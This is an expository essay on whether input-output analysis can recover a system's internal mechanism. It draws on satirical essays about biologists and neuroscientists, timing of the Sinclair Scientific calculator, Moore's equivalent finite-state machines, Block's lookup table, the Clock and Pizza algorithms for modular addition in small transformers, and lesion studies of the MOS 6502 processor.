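# Can Behavioural Analysis Recover the Mechanisms of Systems with Known Internals?

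## What it means to recover a mechanism

In behavioural analysis, an investigator gives a system inputs, records the outputs and sometimes how long they take, and uses these to infer the mechanism inside. The *mechanism* is the system's parts, what each part does, and how they produce the behaviour together. Psychologists reason this way about minds, engineers about competitors' products, and people who test artificial intelligence about their models. Usually they can't look up the true mechanism to check whether their reasoning was good.

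One way to check a method is to try it on a *known system*, meaning one whose mechanism people understand independently of the method. The investigator treats the system as unknown, then compares the answer with the truth. If the two agree at a stated level of detail, the method has *recovered* the mechanism. This check suits any method, including those that open the system up. It goes back at least to two satirical essays in which the investigators have the case open almost from the start.

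### A radio and a computer

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Yuri Lazebnik (2002) wrote about apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. His field published some 10,000 papers a year, but he felt that understanding declined as facts accumulated. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined his colleagues trying to fix a broken transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway.

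Lazebnik's biologists buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds a wire without which the music stops. It leads to a long extendable metal object, which he names the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds a graphite object that the radio also needs, and shows that the radio can work without the metal one. The two camps disagree until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object matters. The objects are presumably two aerials, and the switch a waveband selector. The biologists end up with a full catalogue of parts, connections and the effects of removal, and they can mend a radio if a part has visibly burnt. They cannot mend one in which several adjustable parts have drifted out of tune, because tuning does not change a part's appearance or its connections.

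Joshua Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, moved the story to a computer, which researchers from different neuroscientific specialities study in turn. One researcher puts a cap of electrodes on the motherboard and finds more activity around the disk controller when the computer reads from disk. Others build a camera that images heat, map "networks" of components that warm up together, and trace the ribbon cables. A neurophysiologist lowers a fine electrode into the processor, finds a point that responds weakly to certain numbers, and declares the region a number representation area, but the electrode is picking up one bit in the circuit for floating-point arithmetic. A neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and concludes that the video card is necessary for video.

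Much of this is true, and some of it is useful. By comparing 25 healthy computers with 25 whose disk controllers have failed, the researchers learn to diagnose the fault from heat images, but they still can't explain how the computer works. Brown wants experiments that can refute specific hypotheses about mechanism, because a longer list of effects is not by itself an explanation.

Neither essay reports an experiment. Lazebnik and Brown invented their investigators and decided how far they would get, so their stories show how methods could fail but don't establish that real ones do. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested real methods on a simulated chip from the 1970s in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

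### Four kinds of evidence, on one calculator

An investigator can use four kinds of evidence. *Behaviour* is what a system outputs for each input or sequence of inputs, including the timing if measured. *Recordings* are measurements of the internal parts while the system runs. In a *lesion*, the investigator disables a part to see how the behaviour changes. *Wiring* is the layout of parts and connections, which an investigator can study with the power off. Someone who can only give inputs and see outputs has *black-box access*.

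A pocket calculator is small enough to show the differences. The Sinclair Scientific of 1974 ran on a Texas Instruments chip with three storage registers and room for 320 instructions, and its designers squeezed logarithms and trigonometry into that space by accepting slow, rough answers. Ken Shirriff (2013), in *Reversing Sinclair's amazing 1974 calculator hack*, worked out the entire program, so the truth is available. To find a sine, the calculator in effect starts with an arrow of length one lying flat and turns it by a thousandth of a radian, over and over, until it reaches the angle that the user entered. If C and S are the cosine and sine so far, each turn consists of two updates:

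C ← C − S/1000

S ← S + C/1000

The registers hold decimal digits, so dividing by 1,000 just shifts them three places. For an arccosine, the same loop turns the arrow until its cosine matches the number entered. The answer is the number of turns divided by 1,000.

A patient person with only the keys, the display and a stopwatch could infer a surprising amount about the mechanism. The sine of 0.1 takes under a second and the sine of 1 about 7.5 seconds, so the time grows with the angle, as it would if the machine approached the answer in equal steps. Arccosines come out in whole thousandths, which suggests a step of 0.001. The arccosine of 0.2 is about 1.369, which would be 1,369 steps, and it takes about 15 seconds, or 11 milliseconds a step. The arccosine of 0.0005 is about 1.570, but a real Sinclair runs for 1 minute 48 seconds and displays 0. At 11 milliseconds a step, that is nearly 10,000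 steps, about where a four-digit counter would run out.

Shirriff's reading of the program confirms the guess. At 1.570 radians the cosine is still above 0.0005. One step later it is below zero, which the loop's arithmetic cannot represent, so the loop runs until its counter overflows after 9,999 iterations. But Shirriff learned this from the chip, and every inference from timing alone depends on a guess about what kind of mechanism is inside.

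Recordings would consist of the contents of the three registers at each moment. While the chip calculated a sine, they would include two numbers that moved gradually along the cosine and sine curves, making the method nearly obvious. The method for antilogarithms would be harder to recover because that calculation needs more numbers at once than the chip has registers. The program therefore splits registers, keeping a counter in one part and a running result in another. An analyst who treated each register as a single number would plot meaningless values.

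If someone could disable the instructions for division, division would fail, and so would tangents, logarithms and antilogarithms, which all divide at some point. Sines and cosines would still work. These results would help show which operations share a part, but a person who tested only sines, cosines and tangents might wrongly label that part a tangent centre. Disabling the instructions that tidy a result for display would damage everything, because every operation ends with them.

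Shirriff used the chip's wiring. Visual 6502, a group of enthusiasts who dissolve old chips in acid and photograph them, had a picture of this one. In the program memory, a transistor stands for a zero and a gap for a one, so he could read the instructions off the photograph and work out what they did. He would have learned far less from the rest of the circuit alone, because much the same chip with different memory contents is an ordinary four-function calculator.

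Evidence also differs in whether the investigator chose the inputs. *Passive data* are observations whose inputs the investigator did not choose. A *chosen query* is an input that the investigator selects, often based on earlier answers. The distinction applies to recordings and lesions as well as behaviour, but not to wiring, which involves no inputs. For example, the calculations a student did for homework on a Sinclair calculator over a term would be passive data, and they might never include the arccosine of a number close to zero.

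Sebastian (2000), in *Calculator Forensics*, describes a chosen query for calculators that nobody can open without damaging the case. The user sets the calculator to degrees, enters 9, and presses sine, cosine, tangent, arctangent, arccosine and arcsine in that order. Perfect arithmetic would return 9, but real calculators usually don't, and the error usually differs between models. Most of the error comes from the cosine step. The sine of 9 degrees is about 0.156, and the cosine of 0.156 degrees is about 0.999996, so nearly all the information separating this value from its neighbours is in the last few digits, where chips round differently. Sebastian uses a table of results to trace which manufacturers borrowed whose designs. A match suggests that two chips are related, but it doesn't show how either one computes a sine.

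### Grades of recovery

So a method can succeed by a little or a lot. In the case of the Sinclair the grades run as follows.

1. *Predicting outputs on familiar inputs.* A printed table of sines will do, to the three decimal places that the calculator manages at best.
2. *Predicting outputs on new kinds of input.* The investigator foresees that the arccosine of 0.0005 comes out as 0. The printed table is no help here.
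3. *Naming the algorithm.* The investigator can state that the calculator turns an arrow in steps of a thousandth of a radian.
4. *Mapping the algorithm onto parts.* The investigator can point to the register that holds the cosine, the instructions that perform the turn, and the transistors that store those instructions.

A higher grade does not always include the lower ones. Someone who had correctly named the algorithm would still not predict the 0, because it depends on how the registers treat negative numbers and on the size of the counter. Prediction on new inputs is also a weaker test when those inputs closely resemble the ones already studied.

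They line up fairly well with a scheme from the study of vision. Marr (1982) argued in *Vision* that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition is the only operation that fits what shoppers expect: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or paid for in two piles, and a refund cancels a purchase. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal digits and the schoolbook rule for carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register with no hardware in common. An earlier working paper by Marr, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), listed four levels, with mechanisms such as adders and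 memories between the algorithm and the basic components.

Both grades of prediction concern only part of the top level, which covers what a system computes and why. An investigator could predict every total at a shop's till without knowing why the shop adds up prices. Identifying the algorithm belongs to the middle level, and mapping it onto the system's parts belongs to the bottom level (the bottom two in the 1976 version).

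Although Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, he also thought one could distinguish algorithms by their behaviour, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. The Sinclair's 0 is a failure of this informative kind. Marr's own example was the matching of images from the two eyes. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm for this, but they concluded, mainly from psychophysical experiments on what people perceive, that the brain does not use it. Such experiments also provided the best evidence that their second algorithm was roughly right. However, Marr and Poggio were using behaviour to judge algorithms they had already written down.

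Lazebnik's standard was whether the investigators could repair the radio. Repairing a radio that is out of tune takes more than a map of the parts, because the repairer also needs the right setting for each one. An engineer's circuit diagram includes such quantities, but the biologists' diagrams do not. However, repair is an unreliable sign of understanding, since the biologists in the story can replace a burnt black cylinder with a fresh red one without knowing what it does. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, replied to Lazebnik that genome editors can alter an organism much as a programmer alters code, without any deep understanding of its complexity. Jonas and Kording describe a stricter standard, by which someone understands a part when they can specify its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough for a synthetic replacement to work.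 This standard excludes repairs made without knowing what the part does, but it still allows a replacement that works differently inside, because systems with different internals can be behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for every possible input sequence.

### Structural hypotheses

Before Shirriff studied the photograph, he had written a simulator for related Texas Instruments chips, so he expected certain registers and a certain style of instruction, and he knew what a program memory would look like. He had a *structural hypothesis*, which is an assumption about what kinds of parts and connections a system has, made before analysing the data. The stopwatch argument also needed a structural hypothesis, that the calculator contains a loop with a decimal counter.

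Without an assumption of this kind, the data may not support any conclusion. Marr gives a parallel example from vision. In general, a set of views of an object does not imply anything about its shape, but Shimon Ullman made progress on the problem by assuming that the objects are rigid. For brains, Jonas and Kording think that the right structure would be reasonably easy to test if anyone could hypothesise it, but that the set of possible models is unbelievably large. A wrong hypothesis causes problems too, as when the analyst mistakes a split register for a single number.

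### In what sense a language model is known

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It divides the text so far into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary a score, the *logit*, for that token's coming next. A standard formula turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. It computes the logits from the text through a long series of simple arithmetical operations. The adjustable numbers in these operations are the model's *weights*, and a large model has billions of them. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than written by a programmer. The procedure starts from roughly random values and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens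 that come next in a vast body of text. Further training adjusts the weights to make the model's answers more like those the developers want.

Logits count as behaviour because the program outputs them before it picks a token. Many services return only the finished text, so two people with black-box access to the same model may have quite different amounts of evidence.

Anyone who has the weights is in a much stronger position. They have the complete wiring, can record every intermediate number for any input, and can make a reversible lesion by setting a number to zero. But they mostly lack an equivalent of Shirriff's comments on the 320 instructions. Researchers have traced how some models carry out some narrow tasks, but nobody can state the steps behind most of what a large model does in a form a person could follow. A language model is therefore a known system at the level of its arithmetic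 but a mostly unknown one at the level of its algorithm. When researchers use a method to infer that algorithm, they usually have no known answer to compare the result with, unless someone deliberately trained a particular rule or trait into the model beforehand.

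## Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out what behavioural equivalence means for someone with black-box access to a machine in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). The machines he studied are simple enough that one can prove theorems about the limits of black-box experiments on them.

### Two ways to count pulses

A *finite-state machine* has a limited number of internal states and is in one of them at any time. The current state and the input determine the next state. In Moore's version, the output depends only on the current state. Two such machines are behaviourally equivalent if, starting from their initial states, they give the same output after every input sequence.

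A machine takes electrical pulses as its only input and outputs whether the number so far is even or odd. It needs only two states, and each pulse switches it from one to the other. A second machine has four states, numbered 0 to 3, and counts pulses modulo 4, returning to 0 after 3. It outputs "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3.

| Pulses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
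| State of the two-state machine | E | O | E | O | E | O |
| State of the four-state machine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Report from either machine | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |

The four-state machine's state number is the remainder after dividing the pulse count by 4. That remainder is odd exactly when the count is odd, so the two machines always give the same report. An investigator therefore couldn't learn which machine was in the box by sending pulses, however many they sent.

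A recording of their internal states would quickly distinguish the two machines, because the two-state machine returns to its starting state after two pulses and the other takes four. A lesion can also distinguish them. If someone jams the four-state machine so that it cannot leave state 3, it reports correctly for three pulses and goes wrong at the fourth. Jamming one state of the two-state machine can't produce this pattern, because that machine will go wrong at the first or second pulse.

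However, the result of a lesion depends on how the engineer built the machine. A four-state counter can consist of two switches, one that flips at every pulse and another that flips whenever the first returns to zero. The first switch alone determines the report, so disabling the second would not change the machine's observable behaviour. A lesion study would therefore list the second switch as having no function, even though it distinguishes state 0 from state 2.

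### The smallest equivalent machine

The outputs never depend on whether the machine is in state 0 or state 2, or in state 1 or state 3, so merging each pair gives the two-state machine. Moore proved a general result of this kind for machines that can get from any state to any other. Among all the machines that no experiment can distinguish from a given one, exactly one has the fewest states, apart from differences in the states' names.

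John Myhill and Anil Nerode found a way to define this smallest machine from behaviour alone. Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, presented both men's theorems for a black box that takes any finite sequence of symbols and answers yes or no. Let x and y be two input histories, and let xz be the history x followed by some further symbols z. The histories are equivalent if no continuation separates them:

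x ~ y if, for every z, the machine gives the same answer after xz as after yz.

If some continuation separates histories x and y, the machine must be in different states after them, because the same symbols always lead from the same state to the same answer. If no continuation separates them, the machine does not need to record which one occurred. We can therefore sort all possible histories into groups of equivalent ones and treat each group as a state. Adding a given symbol to any history in a group always leads to the same next group, which gives the transitions. The pulse counters have two groups, the histories of even length and those of odd length. A finite-state machine can produce a given behaviour only if the number of groups is finite.

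This construction depends only on behaviour, so equivalent machines have the same groups and the same smallest machine, and no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish between them. At most, an investigator can recover the smallest machine, which is a compact summary of the behaviour and may well differ from what is in the box.

Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, proved a similar uniqueness result for machines without a fixed initial state, again using only responses. They also distinguished two ways one machine can simulate another. In a *behavioural simulation*, every state of the original has a counterpart in the simulating machine that gives the same outputs for all later inputs. A *strong simulation* also requires the counterparts to stay matched while the machines run. The four-state counter can simulate the two-state one behaviourally, with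 state 0 as the counterpart of "even" and state 1 as the counterpart of "odd". But if the machines start in "even" and state 0, two pulses return the two-state machine to "even" and move the four-state counter to state 2, so the simulation is not strong.

The smallest machine that produces the behaviour still shows the minimum memory the real mechanism must have. For example, a machine with only one state cannot report whether a count is odd. If the investigator has reason to believe the designer did not waste states, the smallest machine is also a sensible guess at the real one. Algorithms that learn a machine from queries are designed to find this smallest machine. A study of a model trained on taxi routes used the Myhill–Nerode comparison of histories as a test.

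### Too few tests

No amount of testing can tell the pulse counters apart. In many other cases, the systems do behave differently, but the investigator is unlikely to find the difference. Suppose one keypad lock opens for a single six-digit code and another never opens. The locks are not behaviourally equivalent, since they respond differently to one code in a million. But an investigator who tries 10,000 different codes at random has only a 1% chance of finding that code. If she initially thought the lock she was testing was equally likely to be either kind, 10,000 failures should lower her probability that it can open from 50% to about 49.7%.

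The working lock can be built with twelve states if it resets after every six digits: one for ready, five for a correct entry in progress, five for an incorrect entry in progress, and one for open. The difficulty is the number of possible input sequences. If two machines with n and m states are not equivalent, some sequence of at most n + m − 2 inputs will distinguish them. For the pulse counters this limit is four inputs, so an investigator who already knew that the boxes had at most two and four states could prove them equivalent with four pulses. For the twelve-state lock and a one-state lock that never opens, the limit is eleven key presses, but there are 100 billion sequences of that length.

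The investigator also needs to get the upper limit on the number of states from somewhere other than the experiments. Moore proved that for any experiment on a machine, other machines would have given the same results, although some further experiment could tell them apart. For example, someone who has only tried a lock's keypad cannot rule out that a single 60-digit code opens it, but someone who opens the case might find the code at once.

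Tests can also destroy the evidence they are meant to collect. Suppose a box with a lamp and two buttons starts in state A, B or C, with the lamp off. The left button turns the lamp on permanently from A or C, and the right button does so from A or B. If the box starts in A, the first button the investigator presses will turn the lamp on for good, and she can't find out which of two possible states the box started in. If she had two identical boxes in the same starting state, she could identify that state by pressing a different button on each. Moore described a machine with this kind of problem, and Calude and colleagues report that physicists have used it as a simple model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

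### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a machine with familiar behaviour and strange internals to argue against a view of intelligence based on a version of the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or machine. The view holds that being intelligent just means having the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the judge types.

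Block imagined programmers who write down all the sensible conversations that could fit into an hour and store them in a machine. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

1. If intelligence were only the capacity to reply sensibly, then anything with that capacity would be intelligent, whatever happened inside it.
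2. A conversation of limited length can take only a finite number of forms, so a machine could in principle store a sensible reply for each stage of each one.
3. Such a machine would have the capacity to reply sensibly.
4. Such a machine would not be intelligent, because it only looks up replies. The intelligence behind them belongs to the programmers.
5. So intelligence is more than that capacity, and depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

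A behaviourist could reject premise 4 and call the table intelligent. That would not matter to someone trying to recover a mechanism, because the table produces its replies differently from a person whether or not it is intelligent.

In Moore's terms, the table is the opposite extreme from the smallest machine, because it has a separate state for every history. With only two possible inputs, a table that covers every history of up to 20 inputs needs 2,097,151 entries. A machine that reports whether one of those inputs has occurred an odd number of times needs two states, however long the history is.

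Block's machine would be impractical to build. If the judge had just ten sensible choices for each word, 100 words of typing would allow 10¹⁰⁰ different messages, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block agreed, but replied that his opponents were offering a definition of intelligence, and that a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible.

This reply serves Block's purpose well, but it is less relevant to someone with a real box. If a box of ordinary size can reply sensibly to anything typed over an hour, it does not contain the full table, and its designers must have found a method that needs less storage. The behaviour and a fact about physical storage together rule out a mechanism that the behaviour alone would allow. However, it is difficult to establish that the box can reply sensibly to *anything* a judge might type, because a judge sees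 a tiny sample of the possible conversations, and a smaller table that covered popular topics might get through that sample.

### Weak and strong equivalence

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same outputs from the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. For example, a machine that multiplies 23 by 14 using the schoolbook method is only weakly equivalent to one that adds up fourteen 23s. Pylyshyn thought that a psychological theory should aim for strong equivalence, which in Marr's scheme means getting the middle level right.

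One reply to the problem of equivalent mechanisms is that response times can reveal the algorithm. A machine that multiplies by repeated addition should take much longer to multiply 23 by 94 than 23 by 14, while a machine that uses the schoolbook method works through two digits in both cases. Pylyshyn accepted response times as evidence of this kind. Timing the Sinclair calculator provided similar evidence, because it took longer to calculate the sines of larger angles.

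If timing counts as part of the behaviour, fewer mechanisms fit, but many still do. A designer could add a pause to the schoolbook machine so that it took as long as the repeated adder. Some mechanisms have matching times without any added pauses, so the problem isn't limited to systems designed to mislead.

In a well-known experiment in the 1960s, Saul Sternberg had people memorise up to six digits, then showed them another digit and asked whether it was in the set. Each additional digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, as if people compared the new digit with the memorised ones one at a time. But James Townsend showed in the 1970s that a system that compares the new digit with all the memorised ones at once can produce the same times.

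Suppose each comparison in the one-at-a-time system lasts a random time that averages 38 milliseconds, and its chance of finishing in the next moment does not depend on how long it has already run. With n digits in memory, the system takes 38n milliseconds on average. Suppose a parallel system has the same total capacity and divides it equally among the unfinished comparisons. When k comparisons are running, each proceeds at 1/k of the full rate. Their combined rate is therefore the full rate, and the next one finishes after 38 milliseconds on average, whatever the value of k. The parallel system also takes 38n milliseconds on average, and its whole distribution of times is the same, so collecting more of these response times would not distinguish the two systems. An investigator would need a different experiment or an assumption about how capacity works.

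People's response times can also depend on what they believe about the task. Stephen Kosslyn found that when people imagined a map and shifted their attention from one place to another, they took longer if the places were further apart. He took this as evidence that mental images have something like spatial extent. Pylyshyn replied that people might be reproducing the time they knew it would take to scan a real map. When he asked people for the compass bearing from one imagined place to another, their response times did not increase with distance.

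A stronger form of the timing reply would let the investigator watch part of the computation. In *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, Malicki (2021) considers an observer who can do this for a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The observer sees the whole tape and the position of the reading head at every step, but not the machine's internal state. She therefore knows how many steps the machine takes and everything it writes along the way.

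Even an observer who sees the tape cannot tell some different machines apart. Malicki proves that every Turing machine has a behavioural equivalent in which no two internal states behave alike. If two states of the original behave alike, he redirects the machine from one to the other, and he deletes a state once nothing leads to it. The same merging turns the four-state counter into the two-state one. He argues that without an independent theory of the mind, nobody could say which of the equivalent machines was the correct model of it. But these machines must all write the same symbols in the same order, so this observer has far fewer candidates left than someone who sees only the answers. For example, the observer could tell the schoolbook method from repeated addition if both had to do their working on the tape.

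### The Clock and the Pizza

Moore's machines and Block's table are invented examples. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how often training produces different mechanisms for the same task. They trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The inputs a and b run from 0 to 58, and the network computes a logit for every possible answer c.

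Many of the networks learned to place the numbers around a circle. A number a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k is the *frequency*. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are about 6.1 degrees apart.

The *Clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described in a similar network, adds the two angles. People do the same when they work out that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The network gets the new point by multiplying the old coordinates:

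cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then compares this point with the point for each candidate answer c, which gives

Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is 1 for the correct answer and smaller for the others.

The *Pizza* algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points. Their midpoint is inside the circle, at

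cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. If the circle is a pizza, the network can find the answer by working out which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. Taking absolute values makes the two opposite slices count as the same. The network also has to turn the half-angle w(a + b)/2 back into w(a + b), and it can do this because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. The result is

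Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock requires the network to multiply two quantities that depend on the input. A transformer can do this with *attention*, the step that combines information from different positions in proportions that depend on the input. The Pizza only needs absolute values, which ordinary artificial neurons can compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero to normal, networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock. The switch from Pizza to Clock came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Networks on both sides of the switch answered every test sum correctly.

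The two logit formulas differ only in the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on the distance between the addends. The table shows the logits at frequency 1 for the answers 20 and 21 on four sums whose correct answer is 20.

| Sum | Distance between addends | Clock logit for 20 | Clock logit for 21 | Pizza logit for 20 | Pizza logit for 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 | 0 | 1.0000 | 0.9943 | 1.0000 | 0.9943 |
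| 5 + 15 | 10 | 1.0000 | 0.9943 | 0.8616 | 0.8567 |
| 0 + 20 | 20 | 1.0000 | 0.9943 | 0.4846 | 0.4818 |
| 25 + 54 | 29 | 1.0000 | 0.9943 | 0.0266 | 0.0265 |

Both algorithms rank 20 first every time. The extra factor is the same for every candidate answer, so it can't change the ranking unless it is zero. It is zero only when the two numbers being added are exactly opposite each other on the circle, which is impossible with 59 equally spaced points. It can happen on a clock face, which has 12 points. The pair 12 and 6 should add up to 6, and the pair 3 and 9 should add up to 12, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre.

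Whether the Clock and the Pizza are behaviourally equivalent depends on which outputs the investigator can see. The two formulas give the same top answer on all 3,481 possible sums modulo 59, so an investigator who saw only the top answers could not tell them apart. One who saw the logits would need just two sums, 10 + 10 and 25 + 54. One who saw only answers sampled from the output probabilities could also find the difference by repeating the sums. If both networks multiplied their logits by 1,000 before converting them to probabilities, the Clock would be right about 99% of the time on every sum. The Pizza would do equally well on 10 + 10 but would be right only about 22% of the time on 25 + 54.

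Unlike the formulas, real networks combine several frequencies, partly because one circle leaves only small gaps between neighbouring answers. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, while six circles were enough for 100%. The effect of distance is still visible in the outputs, however. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among sums with the same distance, relative to how much it varies among all sums. A low ratio means that distance accounts for most of the variation. The ratio was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. Anyone with access to the logits could calculate it.

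An investigator who already has both hypotheses can therefore tell these two networks apart from their outputs. Deriving the hypotheses from the outputs would be much harder. An investigator might see from a table of logits that distance mattered, but not that the network had averaged two points on a circle. Zhong and colleagues knew about the circles because they had looked at the network's internal representations of the numbers. They also had a specific hypothesis, the Clock, and the outputs helped to show that it was wrong for one type of network.

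More than one circuit can also produce the distance factor. Zhong and colleagues showed that it appears in any weighted sum of the four coordinates that treats a and b alike, so they defined the Pizza by its output pattern. The circuits they found in trained networks were more complicated than their textbook version. Someone who assumed that every network they trained was either a Clock or a Pizza would also have mislabelled most of them. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had placed the numbers on circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers.

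### Are the two algorithms really distinct?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one strategy rather than different algorithms. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows that remainders can sometimes identify a number. For example, 10 is the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

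Since 59 is prime, a network cannot split the problem up in this way exactly, but McCracken and colleagues propose that it does so approximately. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on the circle for one frequency. The groups for different frequencies overlap at the correct answer, and the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In many networks, they could replace the first-layer neurons with simple waves without reducing accuracy. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are like two programs that carry out the same search using different data structures, and whether they count as the same mechanism depends on how detailed a description one wants.

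Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disagree with the original account at the finer level too. They examined the signals that reach the neurons after the attention step in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the Clock network had already added the angles, these signals should lie on a circle. In both networks they filled a flat disc, which is what averaging would produce, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The neurons in the Clock network were also most active when a and b were close together, a dependence that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that a true Clock is possible in theory but that the usual kinds of training do not produce one.

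Researchers have not settled on one description since. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the analysis to multiplication, presents the Clock and the Pizza as alternative algorithms but also cites the unified account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the addition network as using the Clock. Whichever account is right, the two trained networks do differ in their measured outputs, 0.17 against 0.85. But if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are correct, the output test distinguished the networks and still led researchers to assign one of them the wrong mechanism, because the true one was not among the hypotheses, even though the people who proposed those hypotheses had access to every weight in the networks.

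## Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Nobody designed the algorithms in the networks that learned modular addition, so researchers can't look up which description of them is right. Jonas and Kording instead chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that people had designed from the transistors upwards. It ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the processor, treating it as a completely recorded brain. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that a real brain would be unsuitable because neuroscientists can't test their methods of analysis without very large recordings, and can't tell whether such recordings will be useful without tested methods.

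Jonas and Kording knew the chip's wiring, could read the state of each transistor at every moment, and could disable any transistor. The experiment therefore tests how well people can analyse data from inside a system, and its results don't carry over directly to black-box access. An investigator with black-box access to the console could have watched the screen and used the joystick. Jonas and Kording had no joystick, because nobody had reconstructed the hardware that reads it, and the simulator was too slow for play anyway. The only input they could choose was which game to run.

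### The correct answer

The Visual 6502 enthusiasts had traced the chip's whole circuit from their photographs. *Measuring the Entropy of the MOS 6502 CPU* describes the result as a list of 1,725 nodes, which are in effect wires, and 3,510 transistors. Each transistor is a switch connected to three wires. The voltage on one of them, the *gate*, turns the switch on, which joins the other two. Because every switch follows the same simple rule, the list was enough to build a simulation that runs real games. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, so a shortage of data can't explain any failure to understand the chip.

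Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* for ten seconds each, producing more than 250 video frames per game. They treated the games as three behaviours of one animal.

Most computer science students learn how a processor like this works. It repeats a cycle that starts with fetching an instruction from memory. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the signals route the numbers to the arithmetic logic unit, and the result goes to a *register*, which stores one byte, or back to memory. The arithmetic logic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, built from one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. On a chip of this type, it can be made from two switches in a row that connect the output wire to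 ground only if both are on. Otherwise the wire stays at 1.

This description maps an algorithm onto the chip's parts, and Jonas and Kording asked whether each method led towards it. The description does not include Donkey Kong, because the game is a list of instructions in a cartridge, and the chip carries them out with the same parts it uses for every other program.

### Parts credited with whole behaviours

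Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each one's gate to a high voltage, which left the transistor permanently on. They counted a game as lost if the system did not draw its first frame.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

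The 186 transistors that each stopped only one game belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, but a researcher looking for specialised parts might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". If a stuck transistor spoils an addition only when it involves carrying a 1 into the top digit, it will stop only the games that happen to do such an addition while starting up, although it has no special connection with them. The cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming, quoted in NOI Group's *Ed Yong in The Atlantic*, recalled a warning from his undergraduate course that if a radio whistles after somebody removes a part, it doesn't follow that the part was there to stop the whistling.

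The 1,565 harmless transistors may still be useful. Drawing one frame of each of three games may use only some of the chip's instructions. Also, forcing a transistor on changes nothing if it is already on whenever it matters, but the chip might fail if the same transistor were stuck off.

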